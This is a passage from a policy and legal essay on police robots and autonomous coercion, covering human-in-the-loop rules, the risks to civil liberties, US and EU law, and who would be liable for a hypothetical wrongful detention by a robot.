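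The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) takes a related position on war. Its Berlin Statement declares it unacceptable for machines to decide on the use of force, and requires that at least one human be responsible for every such decision. According to ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, the group was declaring a new principle and did not claim that law, philosophy or science could prove it. Human Rights Watch's *Case Against Killer Robots* (2012) gives a more practical reason for wanting a human to decide. Emotions can restrain violence as well as cause it, and people are more reluctant to hurt someone they identify with.

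A person about to be shot, however, may care more about surviving than about who decides. If software wrongly killed one person where officers would have killed five, insisting on human decisions would lead to four more deaths. Defenders of dignity could answer that police seldom have to make this choice, because a pilot can have the software's advice and still decide. But the pilot needs enough time to disagree, because someone who approves a shock after glancing at a screen has given the suspect little more consideration than the software did.

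The argument is also stronger in some cases than in others. Few people think a speeding ticket from an automatic camera is an affront to their dignity, and they can contest it before they pay. But the man by the parked cars can't contest a shock before he receives it, so he needs to explain about his sister's car to someone who can believe him.

Blanchard thinks the debate about autonomous weapons focuses too much on killing and neglects other harms, especially domination. In political theory, people are dominated when someone has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that power is never used. A robot that could stop anyone would therefore affect everyone on its route, including people it let pass. Officers with unchecked powers dominate people too, so a robot is worse only if it is harder to argue with, complain about or remove from duty.

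### Fewer people to refuse an order

Tokson's main objection is political. He argues that automated policing helps authoritarian rulers in several ways:

- A ruler needs far fewer people. Someone who wants to control a city by force now has to win over a large number of officers. With an automated force, a small group would be enough, and at the extreme one person could do it.
- Machines do not hesitate to follow orders, whereas the South Korean soldiers in the National Assembly held back.
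- There are fewer witnesses. Police officers can document abuses and tell the public about them, and an automated force has hardly any officers to do so.
- Coercion becomes cheap. A government can deter opponents with what amounts to a huge police force without paying its wages.

He applies this to local government as well as dictatorships. Powerful American sheriffs have a long history of corruption, and one who controlled an automated force would have fewer people around to notice it. The legal right to protest would mean little if robots attacked anyone who protested. Human Rights Watch made a shorter version of the argument in 2012, warning that dictators could use robots against their own people without fearing that the troops would turn on them.

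The evidence is stronger for surveillance than for force. Tokson cites early findings that fewer people protest after public safety agencies acquire AI surveillance, but nobody can yet study a city policed by autonomous robots. Human officers are an unreliable safeguard, since many police forces have carried out brutal orders. An automated force would still depend on technicians and suppliers, some of whom could refuse to help. Even so, officers who sometimes refuse orders are worth having when the alternative is a government that nobody can disobey.

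#### One pilot with many robots

Having pilots does not fully answer Tokson's objection, because one pilot may serve many robots. Suppose a city replaces 1,000 patrol officers with 1,000 robots and 50 pilots, and the mayor orders them to break up a peaceful protest. If one person in five refuses, the old force loses 200 officers. In the new force, ten pilots refuse, but the other 40 can take over their robots, so the refusals delay the order without reducing the number of robots available to carry it out.

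Whistleblowing also becomes less likely as the number of people involved falls. If each person has a 1 per cent chance of exposing an abuse, independently of the others, a force of 1,000 will almost certainly have at least one whistleblower. The chance falls to about 39 per cent with 50 pilots and 5 per cent with five. The real figures would be different, since people encourage one another to speak out or keep quiet, but a smaller group would still be less likely to include a whistleblower.

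Requiring a pilot to control each encounter limits what the mayor can do, because the 40 willing pilots can restrain only 40 people at once, however many robots the city owns. The rule therefore guards against concentrated power as well as mistakes, which is a reason to keep it even if software becomes better than pilots at judging threats. The rule would no longer limit the mayor in this way if one pilot could order 25 robots to advance and push together. It also doesn't limit surveillance, because all 1,000 robots can keep filming the crowd while the pilots are busy.

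### The case for letting software decide

Supporters of police robots base their case on how human officers act now. *Robocops to the Rescue?* (Hamilton and Shackelford, 2025) recounts the death of Roger Fortson, a 23-year-old US airman. In May 2024, Florida deputies went to the wrong apartment and knocked. Fortson opened the door holding a gun pointed at the floor, and they shot him six times. Body camera video shows that they fired before asking him to drop the gun.

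Hamilton and Shackelford argue that robots could reduce misconduct by cutting the number of face-to-face encounters. They also credit the machines with an "inherent technological objectivity" that could reduce racial bias under proper management. *Global Perspectives on Addressing Police Misconduct with Robocops* (2026) makes much the same case and also stresses ethical use. These arguments support using robots in policing, but they don't justify autonomous force. In one of Hamilton and Shackelford's examples, homeowners in Mountain View, California, reported a man brandishing a knife. People watching video from a police drone saw no visible weapon and decided how to respond, and officers resolved the situation without force.

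An advocate of autonomous coercion could still build on their argument, starting with fear. A robot at Fortson's door would have had no life to protect and so no reason to fire, and its pilot would have been just as safe. Fear is therefore a reason to send a machine instead of a deputy, but it favours software over a pilot only if pilots often panic about the danger to other people.

**Consistency** is a better argument. Isaacs and colleagues note that American police are more likely to stop, search and arrest Black people, and that a robot could stop every driver who commits a particular offence or none of them. People would still choose where to send the robot, and a flaw in its software would affect every encounter in the city. But engineers could correct that flaw in every robot overnight, while no department could change the habits of 1,000 officers that quickly.

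**Testing** is the strongest of the three. A department can run software through thousands of recorded or simulated encounters before deploying it, which it can't do with a recruit. If the software makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it wrongly uses force in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a mistake, and showing fewer than 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

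A simulator could produce that many, but the results would hold on the street only if the simulated people behaved like real ones. The gap between the two tests of Corsight's face-matching software shows how much conditions matter. The department would have to repeat the tests after any important update, and it would need correct answers to score the software against. A panel of judges would agree that a robot should not shock someone who has surrendered, but would disagree about many of the cases that end up in court.

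The case for autonomy is strongest when someone is killing people and no pilot can connect in time. The robots in McClurg's simulated school steered themselves, and the ones with smoke helped most. A mistake with smoke does limited harm, and several people could die while the robot waits for a pilot. That could justify a narrow exception for mild interference in an extreme emergency, but not an autonomous gun, because a mistake with a gun would do as much harm as the robot was meant to prevent.

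In a 2022 article republished by Common Dreams (2022), the ACLU recommends laws against any use of force by police robots, including pushing, nudging or pressing people. The advantage of such a broad ban is that it leaves no exception for school shootings that police could gradually extend to ordinary arrests.

### Coercion that nobody meant to automate

A police department could reject autonomous coercion in its written policy and still end up with some, because of how it sets up its robots.

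| Situation | What the software does | Last human decision |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot orders a flagged man to wait | Chooses whom the pilot looks at | The order to wait |
| A robot blocks a man's path while a pilot connects | Detains him | Turning on automatic blocking |
| A robot follows a face match until police arrive | Stays close behind him | Adding someone's face to the watchlist |
| The link fails while the robot's arm is holding someone | Lets go or keeps holding | Choosing what happens when the link fails |
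| A robot acts unless the pilot cancels within ten seconds | Uses force when the time runs out | Giving the robot that rule |
| A patrolling robot leaves its thermal camera on | Scans every house it passes | Switching on the camera |

A human makes the coercive decision about the particular person only in the first row, and automation bias can weaken even that decision. In the other rows, someone made a general choice earlier, and the software applied it to people nobody had considered. Even following someone can become a detention if the robot stays close enough.

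Engineers would say the ten-second rule puts a human *on* the loop. The person supervises the machine and can stop it, but it doesn't need approval to act. This would appeal to a department with too few pilots, because no robot would have to wait. But if the pilot is busy with another encounter, the robot will go ahead, and the record will still show that a human had the chance to object.

The thermal camera is the most immediate problem because some patrol robots already carry one. Under the rule in *Kyllo*, a robot that kept its thermal camera pointed at homes would be searching them without anyone having chosen which ones to search. A department could begin autonomous searches by accident, even with a robot that has no arm or weapon.

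One way to deal with these cases is to write rules about what happens to the person, regardless of who or what makes the decision. The Policing Project's rule against obstructing people applies whether the software or the pilot blocks someone, so nobody would have to settle how autonomous the robot was. However, the rule covers only intentional obstruction. If software parks the robot in a doorway to get a better camera angle, the rule doesn't cover the people stuck inside, because no one intended to hold them.

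### The military comparison

The military version of the question gets far more attention. In 2026, three US House members from both parties introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, it would require human oversight, approval or a human in the loop whenever the armed forces intentionally use an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon to kill, except in missile defence. Pentagon policy already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the bill would put human oversight into federal law.

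Governments have also discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and the Secretary-General called for a binding treaty by 2026. That convention covers armed conflict and excludes riots and isolated violence, so new rules under it would not apply to ordinary policing. The American bill would not either, because it applies only to the Defense Department. Even if Congress extended it to police, it would cover only intentionally lethal uses, not a robot that shocked people or pinned them down.

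The case against autonomous force is stronger for police than for armies. Soldiers may attack enemy fighters for being on the other side, but police have to justify force by what a particular person is doing, which takes more of the judgement that Asaro describes. Police also have less need for autonomy. Armies may need it because missiles can arrive too fast for a human to respond, or because an enemy may jam the radio link to a weapon. Police dealing with a man who is pulling at car doors are unlikely to face either problem.

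For the first five years, the bill would require commanders to verify targets generated by AI using a source that isn't AI. This rule would also be useful to police departments, whose pilots could follow it before acting on a flag. But the bill's main requirement would be a poor model because it accepts oversight as an alternative to approval. A police department could claim to meet it with one officer who watches 20 robots and has a button to cancel their actions before they happen.

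## Which rules keep a human in control, and who answers for mistakes?

American rules on police robots mostly concern weapons. Few specify whether a person or software must make a decision, although New York's police require a human operator for their tactical robots and a proposal in Atlanta would stop the city from buying autonomous weapons. European law restricts some automated decisions directly. If a pilot in the United States wrongly detains someone, the pilot, the police department and the robot's maker may each have a good defence, so the detained person can lose against all three.

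### New York's policy and the Massachusetts bill

The NYPD's *Remote Controlled Robots* (2026) is the department's policy on three tactical robots: a Boston Dynamics Spot, which officers call Digidog, and two small tracked machines. *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), or H.5444, is a Massachusetts House bill that would cover almost every robot in the state, with exemptions for the armed forces and their contractors. The table compares the two. A disrupter is a tool that breaks up a suspected bomb, often with a jet of water.

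| | NYPD policy | Massachusetts H.5444 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | None | A crime, with narrow exceptions for police |
| Less-lethal force | None, and no immobilising a suspect | Gas and projectiles count as weapons, and restraining a person is a crime |
| Entry to private property | No court approval, because officers use the robots only in emergencies | A warrant if an officer would need one, but only for robots with a weapon or disrupter |
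| Human control | An operator at the scene controls the robot throughout | No rule |
| Reporting | An internal log of each deployment, and no video | Quarterly reports on robots with a weapon or disrupter, which the state publishes each year |

The New York policy would not allow the imagined shift. It requires operators to be at the scene rather than in a distant control room. Officers may not use the robots for routine patrol, traffic enforcement or crowd control, or combine them with facial recognition.

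The policy is weaker on searches. The department does not seek court approval because it regards every deployment as an emergency. But it also lists "evidence searches at inaccessible locations" among the robots' uses, and a search for evidence is not always urgent. The robots also carry thermal cameras. Officers must still follow the Constitution, so they may need a warrant, but the policy gives operators little guidance on when they need one.

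The department wrote these limits itself and can rewrite them. City councilmember Jennifer Gutierrez wants to make some of them law. According to CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots*, her bill would ban armed police robots and any use of a robot that is likely to injure someone. It would not apply to drones.

H.5444 would apply to anyone who might arm a robot. In the House debate, Representative Michael Day mentioned a Tennessee man who had been preparing to attack an electricity substation with a drone bomb, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette. Making, selling, possessing or operating an armed robot would carry at least 18 months in custody. Police could still use one to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. They could also test armed robots and train with them, although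 an apparent numbering mistake in the bill leaves out training for bomb disposal.

None of these exceptions allows force against a person. A separate offence would apply to anyone, including police on duty, who knowingly uses a robot to physically restrain someone. An operator in Massachusetts who used a robot to gas a suspect and then drove it onto them, as the Lubbock bomb squad did, would probably commit both offences.

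The bill has no rule on autonomy, but it would cover robots that respond to sensors as well as those that follow commands. A department that programmed its robots to grip suspects would break the law even if no pilot took part. Because the bill says "knowingly", a department probably wouldn't break the law if its robot trapped someone in a doorway by accident. The bill also doesn't define "physically restrain", which must include holding a man's wrist but might not include parking across his path.

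Its warrant rule is narrower than the one in the Policing Project's model rules because it does not cover unarmed robots that carry only cameras. The Fourth Amendment would still apply to those robots.

The House passed H.5444 on 20 May 2026 by 155 votes to 1, but the bill does not appear to have become law. At the end of August, a month after the formal legislative session closed, LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026) still listed it in a Senate committee.

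Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, had pointed out that legislators could also pass the proposal as part of a larger economic development bill. The Senate added a ban on armed robots to its version of that bill in July, according to WestfordCAT's *Mass. Senate passes economic development bill with Cronin’s crypto ATM ban* (2026). It is unclear whether the ban became law. The Senate adopted a similar amendment in 2024, according to Senator Michael Moore's *Senate Approves $2.86 Billion to Boost Life Sciences, Climate Tech, A.I*, but legislators were still trying to pass a ban two years later.

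### San Francisco's reversal and California's veto

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 on 29 November 2022 to let police use remote-controlled robots with explosives in extreme circumstances. A week later, after strong criticism, the board unanimously reversed its decision, according to Faulkner in *San Francisco bans use of lethal robots in policing*. The police had called the robots a last resort, but EFF had warned before the first vote that police often start using emergency equipment for everyday work.

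The reversal applied only to deadly force, not to less-lethal force or searches. Both votes were based on the assumption that a person would operate the robot. A separate California law requires police to report every year on how they use military equipment, including remotely piloted ground vehicles.

California's legislature tried to go further in 2024 with AB 2681, a bill that would have made it an infraction, the least serious kind of offence, to make, sell or operate an armed robot. Police Magazine (2024) reported that the bill had no exception for police. Both chambers approved it unanimously, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

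Newsom wrote that police sometimes use "remotely operated robots to deploy less-lethal force" against armed suspects behind barricades, according to DroneXL's *California governor vetoes ban on armed police drones* (2024). He wanted police to keep that option so they could drive suspects into the open or protect officers. His argument supports letting a human operator use gas in a siege, but not arming a patrol robot or letting software decide when to use force. A bill with one exception for sieges could have met his objection. H.5444 has no such exception, so it is open to the same objection.

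Other state bills differ on whether to include police. A New York State bill would exempt them, while a Montana proposal would apply to local police too, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*.

### Proposals for new American rules

Atlanta's proposed H.A.L.T. Act (Human Authority over Lethal Technology) would ban the city from buying or accepting autonomous weapons and weaponised AI systems, according to WSB-TV's *As AI in policing grows more powerful, Atlanta leaders debate* (2026). Councilmember Liliana Bakhtiari, who introduced it, says Atlanta is not considering such weapons now but cities should act early. She says the act would also ban drones with Tasers. Because the proposal is about weapons, it would not obviously stop an unarmed robot from blocking someone's path.

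Federal aviation rules prohibit armed drones, as Isaacs and colleagues noted in 2023. The De-escalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2026, a federal bill that Senator Jim Justice supports, would require the aviation regulator to create a streamlined approval process for drones that carry non-lethal weapons such as Tasers.

*Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (Guariglia, 30 November 2026) says many Americans are realising that no laws protect them from police enforcement by armed drones and robots. This is nearly true for ground robots but slightly too broad for drones, since Isaacs and colleagues counted seven states with laws on arming drones.

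EFF, where Guariglia works, had set out its own demands in June:

- The rules should cover both drones and ground robots.
- They should forbid any bodily harm, including harm from pepper spray, rubber bullets, Tasers or a deliberate collision.
- Cities and states should not buy armed drones or robots at all.

By this standard, San Francisco's ban and the New York City bill are too narrow, because the ban covers only deadly force and the bill leaves out drones. H.5444 comes closer, but a drone that rams someone may not count as carrying a weapon.

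EFF thinks legislators have little time to act. The chief executive of Skydio, a major supplier of police drones, said in June that it was misguided for a company to write policies banning certain uses of its products. He was answering a question about the military, but EFF argues that whether police arm their drones currently depends more on company ethics than on any law. Another company planned trials in Georgia and Florida schools, using drones that crash into an attacker or spray irritants.

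#### Extending the law on officers to robots

Isaacs and colleagues suggest that a simple law could list the existing rules for officers that also apply to robots. They would test each rule with three questions:

- Do we want robots to do this job at all?
- Do robots need as much freedom as officers who are in danger?
- Does the harm that the rule prevents also arise with a robot?

For example, American police must give warnings before questioning someone in custody, to protect people from pressure to confess. A suspect may feel at least as much pressure from a robot, so a pilot who arrests someone should have to give the same warnings. But the rules that allow searches for an officer's safety would often fail the second question.

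The authors think holding robots to the same rules as officers would still not be enough, partly because they consider those rules inadequate. If a city did allow robots to use force, the authors would require the weapon to stay locked until a supervisor had approved its use and certified that it followed the department's guidelines. They would also require independent public reviews afterwards.

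That lock would do more to prevent autonomous force than a written promise of human control, because the software could not fire by itself. It would also record who gave permission. However, it would slow the response, and a supervisor looking at the same screen as the pilot could accept the same wrong flag.

Another proposed rule would require local legislators to approve each narrowly defined type of robot. The NYPD acquired Spot and Knightscope K5 robots without the city council's authorisation, using money from property that police had seized. Under the proposed rule, an update that let a patrol robot detain people would need a new vote.

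### What European law adds

The EU leaves most rules on police force to its member countries, but it limits how police may use AI and personal data. Since 2 February 2025, its AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to look for missing people and the victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. The country must have a law that allows it, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start using it before they have approval, but they must apply within 24 hours.

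A patrol robot that compared every passer-by's face with a general list of wanted people, as Dubai's DPR2 can, would be illegal in the EU. Even when live facial recognition is lawful, police may not base a decision that harms someone's legal position only on the system's output. A robot that blocked someone's path because of a face match, before a human had checked it, would probably break this rule.

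For human oversight, the Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people in charge can understand the output, watch for automation bias, reject the output and stop the system. For facial recognition, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although a country can exempt police if it considers this disproportionate. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind.

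The ban on live facial recognition doesn't apply to software that flags behaviour, such as someone pulling at car doors, because it isn't identifying anyone. But the EU's 2016 Law Enforcement Directive generally bars police from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that seriously affect a person. National law can make exceptions if it includes safeguards such as the right to have a human step in.

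It is hard to tell whether a decision is "solely" automated when a pilot might approve every flag within three seconds. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem under the General Data Protection Regulation, in a case about a German company whose credit scores lenders relied on heavily. The court ruled that producing the score could itself be an automated decision, even though the lender formally decided on the loan. By the same reasoning, a flag that pilots nearly always approve could count as the decision to stop someone. The case was not about police, so it does not settle the question for them.

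### Which rules address autonomous coercion

| Rule | Status | How it treats autonomous coercion |
|---|---|---|
| NYPD policy | In force | Expressly requires manual control of three tactical robots |
| San Francisco's 2022 reversal | In force | Assumes a human operator |
| California AB 2681 | Vetoed | Restricts weapons, and the veto assumes a human operator |
| Massachusetts H.5444 | Not known to be law | Bans restraint by robot, whether a pilot or software controls it |
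| Atlanta's H.A.L.T. Act | Proposed | Expressly bars the city from acquiring autonomous weapons |
| EU AI Act | Live face recognition rules in force | Expressly bars harmful legal decisions based only on a match |
| EU Law Enforcement Directive | In force | Expressly restricts decisions based solely on automated processing |

No American rule in force covers an autonomous patrol robot that detains someone without using a weapon. The NYPD policy would forbid such a detention, but only by machines that are not allowed to patrol.

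### One wrongful detention

Suppose a nurse in an American city is walking home at 11 p.m. when a patrol robot's software wrongly matches her face to a photo of a woman wanted for robbery. The robot's pilot, who has four other alerts waiting, looks at the two pictures for six seconds and decides to detain her. He blocks her path with the robot and orders her to stay. She holds her hospital pass up to the camera, but the pilot has already turned to the next alert. Officers arrive 35 minutes later, see at once that she is four inches shorter than the wanted woman, and let her go.

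She is unhurt but wants compensation. American courts seem not to have ruled on a detention by robot, so most of the law that follows comes from cases about human officers.

#### The pilot

The nurse can sue the pilot under Section 1983, a federal law that covers state and local officials who violate someone's constitutional rights. It does not cover federal agents, such as ICE agents, and the Supreme Court has made similar claims against them very hard to bring.

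Proving that the pilot stopped the wrong person is not enough to show that the stop was unlawful. In *Hill v. California* (1971), police had grounds to arrest Hill and went to his flat. There they found a man named Miller, who fitted Hill's description, and arrested him even though he gave his name and showed identification. The Supreme Court found the arrest lawful because the mistake was reasonable. The nurse would point out that those officers found Miller in Hill's own home, while the pilot had only a face match and could have noticed her height.

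Even if a judge agrees that the stop was unconstitutional, the pilot can claim qualified immunity. The nurse then has to show that earlier cases had clearly established her right. Isaacs and colleagues describe how strict this test can be. One court had ruled that police could not release a dog on a suspect who was lying down, but a later court decided that this ruling did not clearly establish the rights of a man who was sitting with his arms raised.

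A pilot's lawyer could find many more differences between a robot and an officer on foot. Judges may also grant immunity without deciding whether the conduct was unconstitutional, so the next victim may have no precedent either. The November 2026 ruling against arrests based on uncorroborated AI would help the nurse, but it came from one trial judge and concerned an arrest, not a brief stop.

Her best claim may be about the length of the stop, which was 35 minutes. Courts long ago limited how long police may take over a stop, and that limit applies however they carry out the stop. The pilot ignored the one piece of evidence she offered.

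#### The police department

A city cannot claim qualified immunity, but it is not automatically responsible for what its employees do. Under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), the nurse has to show that a city policy or custom caused the violation. Poor training can count if the city was deliberately indifferent to the danger, and proving that usually requires evidence of earlier incidents.

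A robot makes this easier in one respect, because somebody at the department chose the match threshold, the number of robots per pilot and what a robot does while it waits, whereas an officer's bad habits are hard to trace to a policy. A written setting that makes every robot block a person's path after a match looks very much like a policy. The claim would be stronger still if the software had detained her before the pilot connected, because choosing that setting would have been the last human decision before the detention.

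The city would argue that its rules required pilots to check each match carefully, and that this pilot broke them. The nurse would need to show that nobody could follow those rules with so many flags waiting. If the court instead finds that the pilot made a reasonable mistake, the nurse will probably lose against the city too, because there would be no violation to blame on its policy.

She could also sue for false imprisonment under state law. Her chances depend on the state, since many states have their own immunities for police and cities.

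#### The robot's maker

Section 1983 rarely applies to a private company that only sells equipment, so the nurse would probably have to rely on product liability. American product liability law mainly compensates physical injury and property damage, and the robot never touched her, which would weaken her case.

She would also need to identify a defect. Isaacs and colleagues divide the harm that police robots do into three kinds and suggest who should pay for each:

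| What went wrong | Their example | Who should be liable |
|---|---|---|
| Police put the robot to a harmful use | Malicious force against a suspect | Police, and sometimes the maker if it left out an obvious safeguard |
| The robot malfunctioned | A patrol robot runs into a bystander | Usually the maker, unless police used the robot in an unsuitable way |
| The robot did its job in a dangerous way nobody predicted | It catches a robber but injures bystanders | Perhaps both |

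For malfunctions, they suggest letting courts use the accident and the robot's data to infer that the maker was at fault, unless the maker can show otherwise. But a false match is not necessarily a malfunction. If the maker told the city to expect one false match in every 5,000 faces, software that wrongly flags the nurse may be working as promised.

A claim about the control screen might be more promising. The maker could have displayed the wanted woman's height, or required the pilot to confirm a second identifying detail before the robot blocked anyone. If other customers had already reported hasty approvals, the nurse could argue that a reasonable company would have added such a safeguard.

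#### Where responsibility can disappear

The pilot, the department and the maker can each blame another. The pilot relied on software the department told him to use. The department had a rule about checking matches. The maker sold a tool for producing leads and left the decision to a trained human. Even if all of this is true, the nurse still spent 35 minutes between a wall and a van because of a mistake she did not make.

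Having a pilot can even make her case harder, because the city and the maker can both argue that he made the decision, although they designed the conditions in which he had six seconds to make it.

Isaacs and colleagues propose making police more liable as they automate more. This reverses the usual proposal for self-driving cars, where responsibility moves to the maker as the driver does less. They argue that self-driving cars can be better than people at locating objects, but the researchers saw no evidence in 2023 that robots were better at judging whether someone is suspicious or dangerous. Greater liability would also give a department a financial reason to hire enough pilots, but it would have little effect if the department could still use today's legal defences to avoid paying.

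### The records a claimant would need

The nurse cannot prove most of this from what she saw on the street. She needs the department's records, and some of the maker's.

| Record | What it could show | Most useful against |
|---|---|---|
| Both photographs, the match score and the threshold | Whether a careful person would have noticed the difference | Pilot and maker |
| The times of the flag, the pilot's first look and the order to stay | That the pilot took six seconds | Pilot |
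| Other flags waiting and robots assigned to the pilot | That the pilot had too much work | Department |
| A log that separates the pilot's commands from the software's movements | Who or what blocked her path | All three |
| The robot's settings, with the dates and authors of any changes | That the department had a policy of automatic blocking | Department |
| Earlier false matches and complaints | That someone already knew about the problem | Department and maker |
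| Video and sound until her release | That she showed her pass and got no answer | Pilot |

Existing reporting rules would provide little information about what an operator saw or how long they took to decide. The NYPD's log for tactical robots records the date, time, place, purpose, operator and who authorised the deployment. The department keeps no video, sound or sensor data from those robots. This protects the privacy of people whose homes the robots enter, but someone injured by a robot could not replay what the operator saw. The quarterly reports under H.5444 would state the target and the reason for using a robot with a weapon or disrupter, but would not have to name its operator or record how long anyone took to decide.

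The EU's AI Act has a better list of records for facial recognition. Once the requirements for high-risk systems apply, the software must be able to log the time of each use, the database it searched, the images that produced a match and the people who checked the result. Police must generally keep the logs for at least six months. The nurse would also want to know what else was on the pilot's screen, but the Act does not specifically require a record of that.

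Isaacs and colleagues suggest recording every deployment in full and deleting the video after a fixed period unless it relates directly to an investigation. For detentions, a complaint should also stop the deletion, because the nurse might not find a lawyer for months. American federal courts can penalise a party that loses electronic evidence it should have kept for a lawsuit, but they cannot recover a log that nobody created. If the maker objects that its records contain trade secrets, a judge can order it to show them to the nurse's lawyers in confidence.

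Because lawsuits may fail even with good records, the paper also proposes a compensation fund for people harmed by police robots. The fund would be modelled on the American programme for vaccine injuries, which Congress created in the 1980s and funds with a tax on vaccines. Makers and police departments would pay into the robot fund, and the charge for each product could depend partly on the value of past successful claims against its maker or that class of robot. Qualified immunity would not apply, because people would claim against the fund, not an officer. The nurse would not have to prove which of the three was to blame, but she would still need a record showing that the robot had held her.
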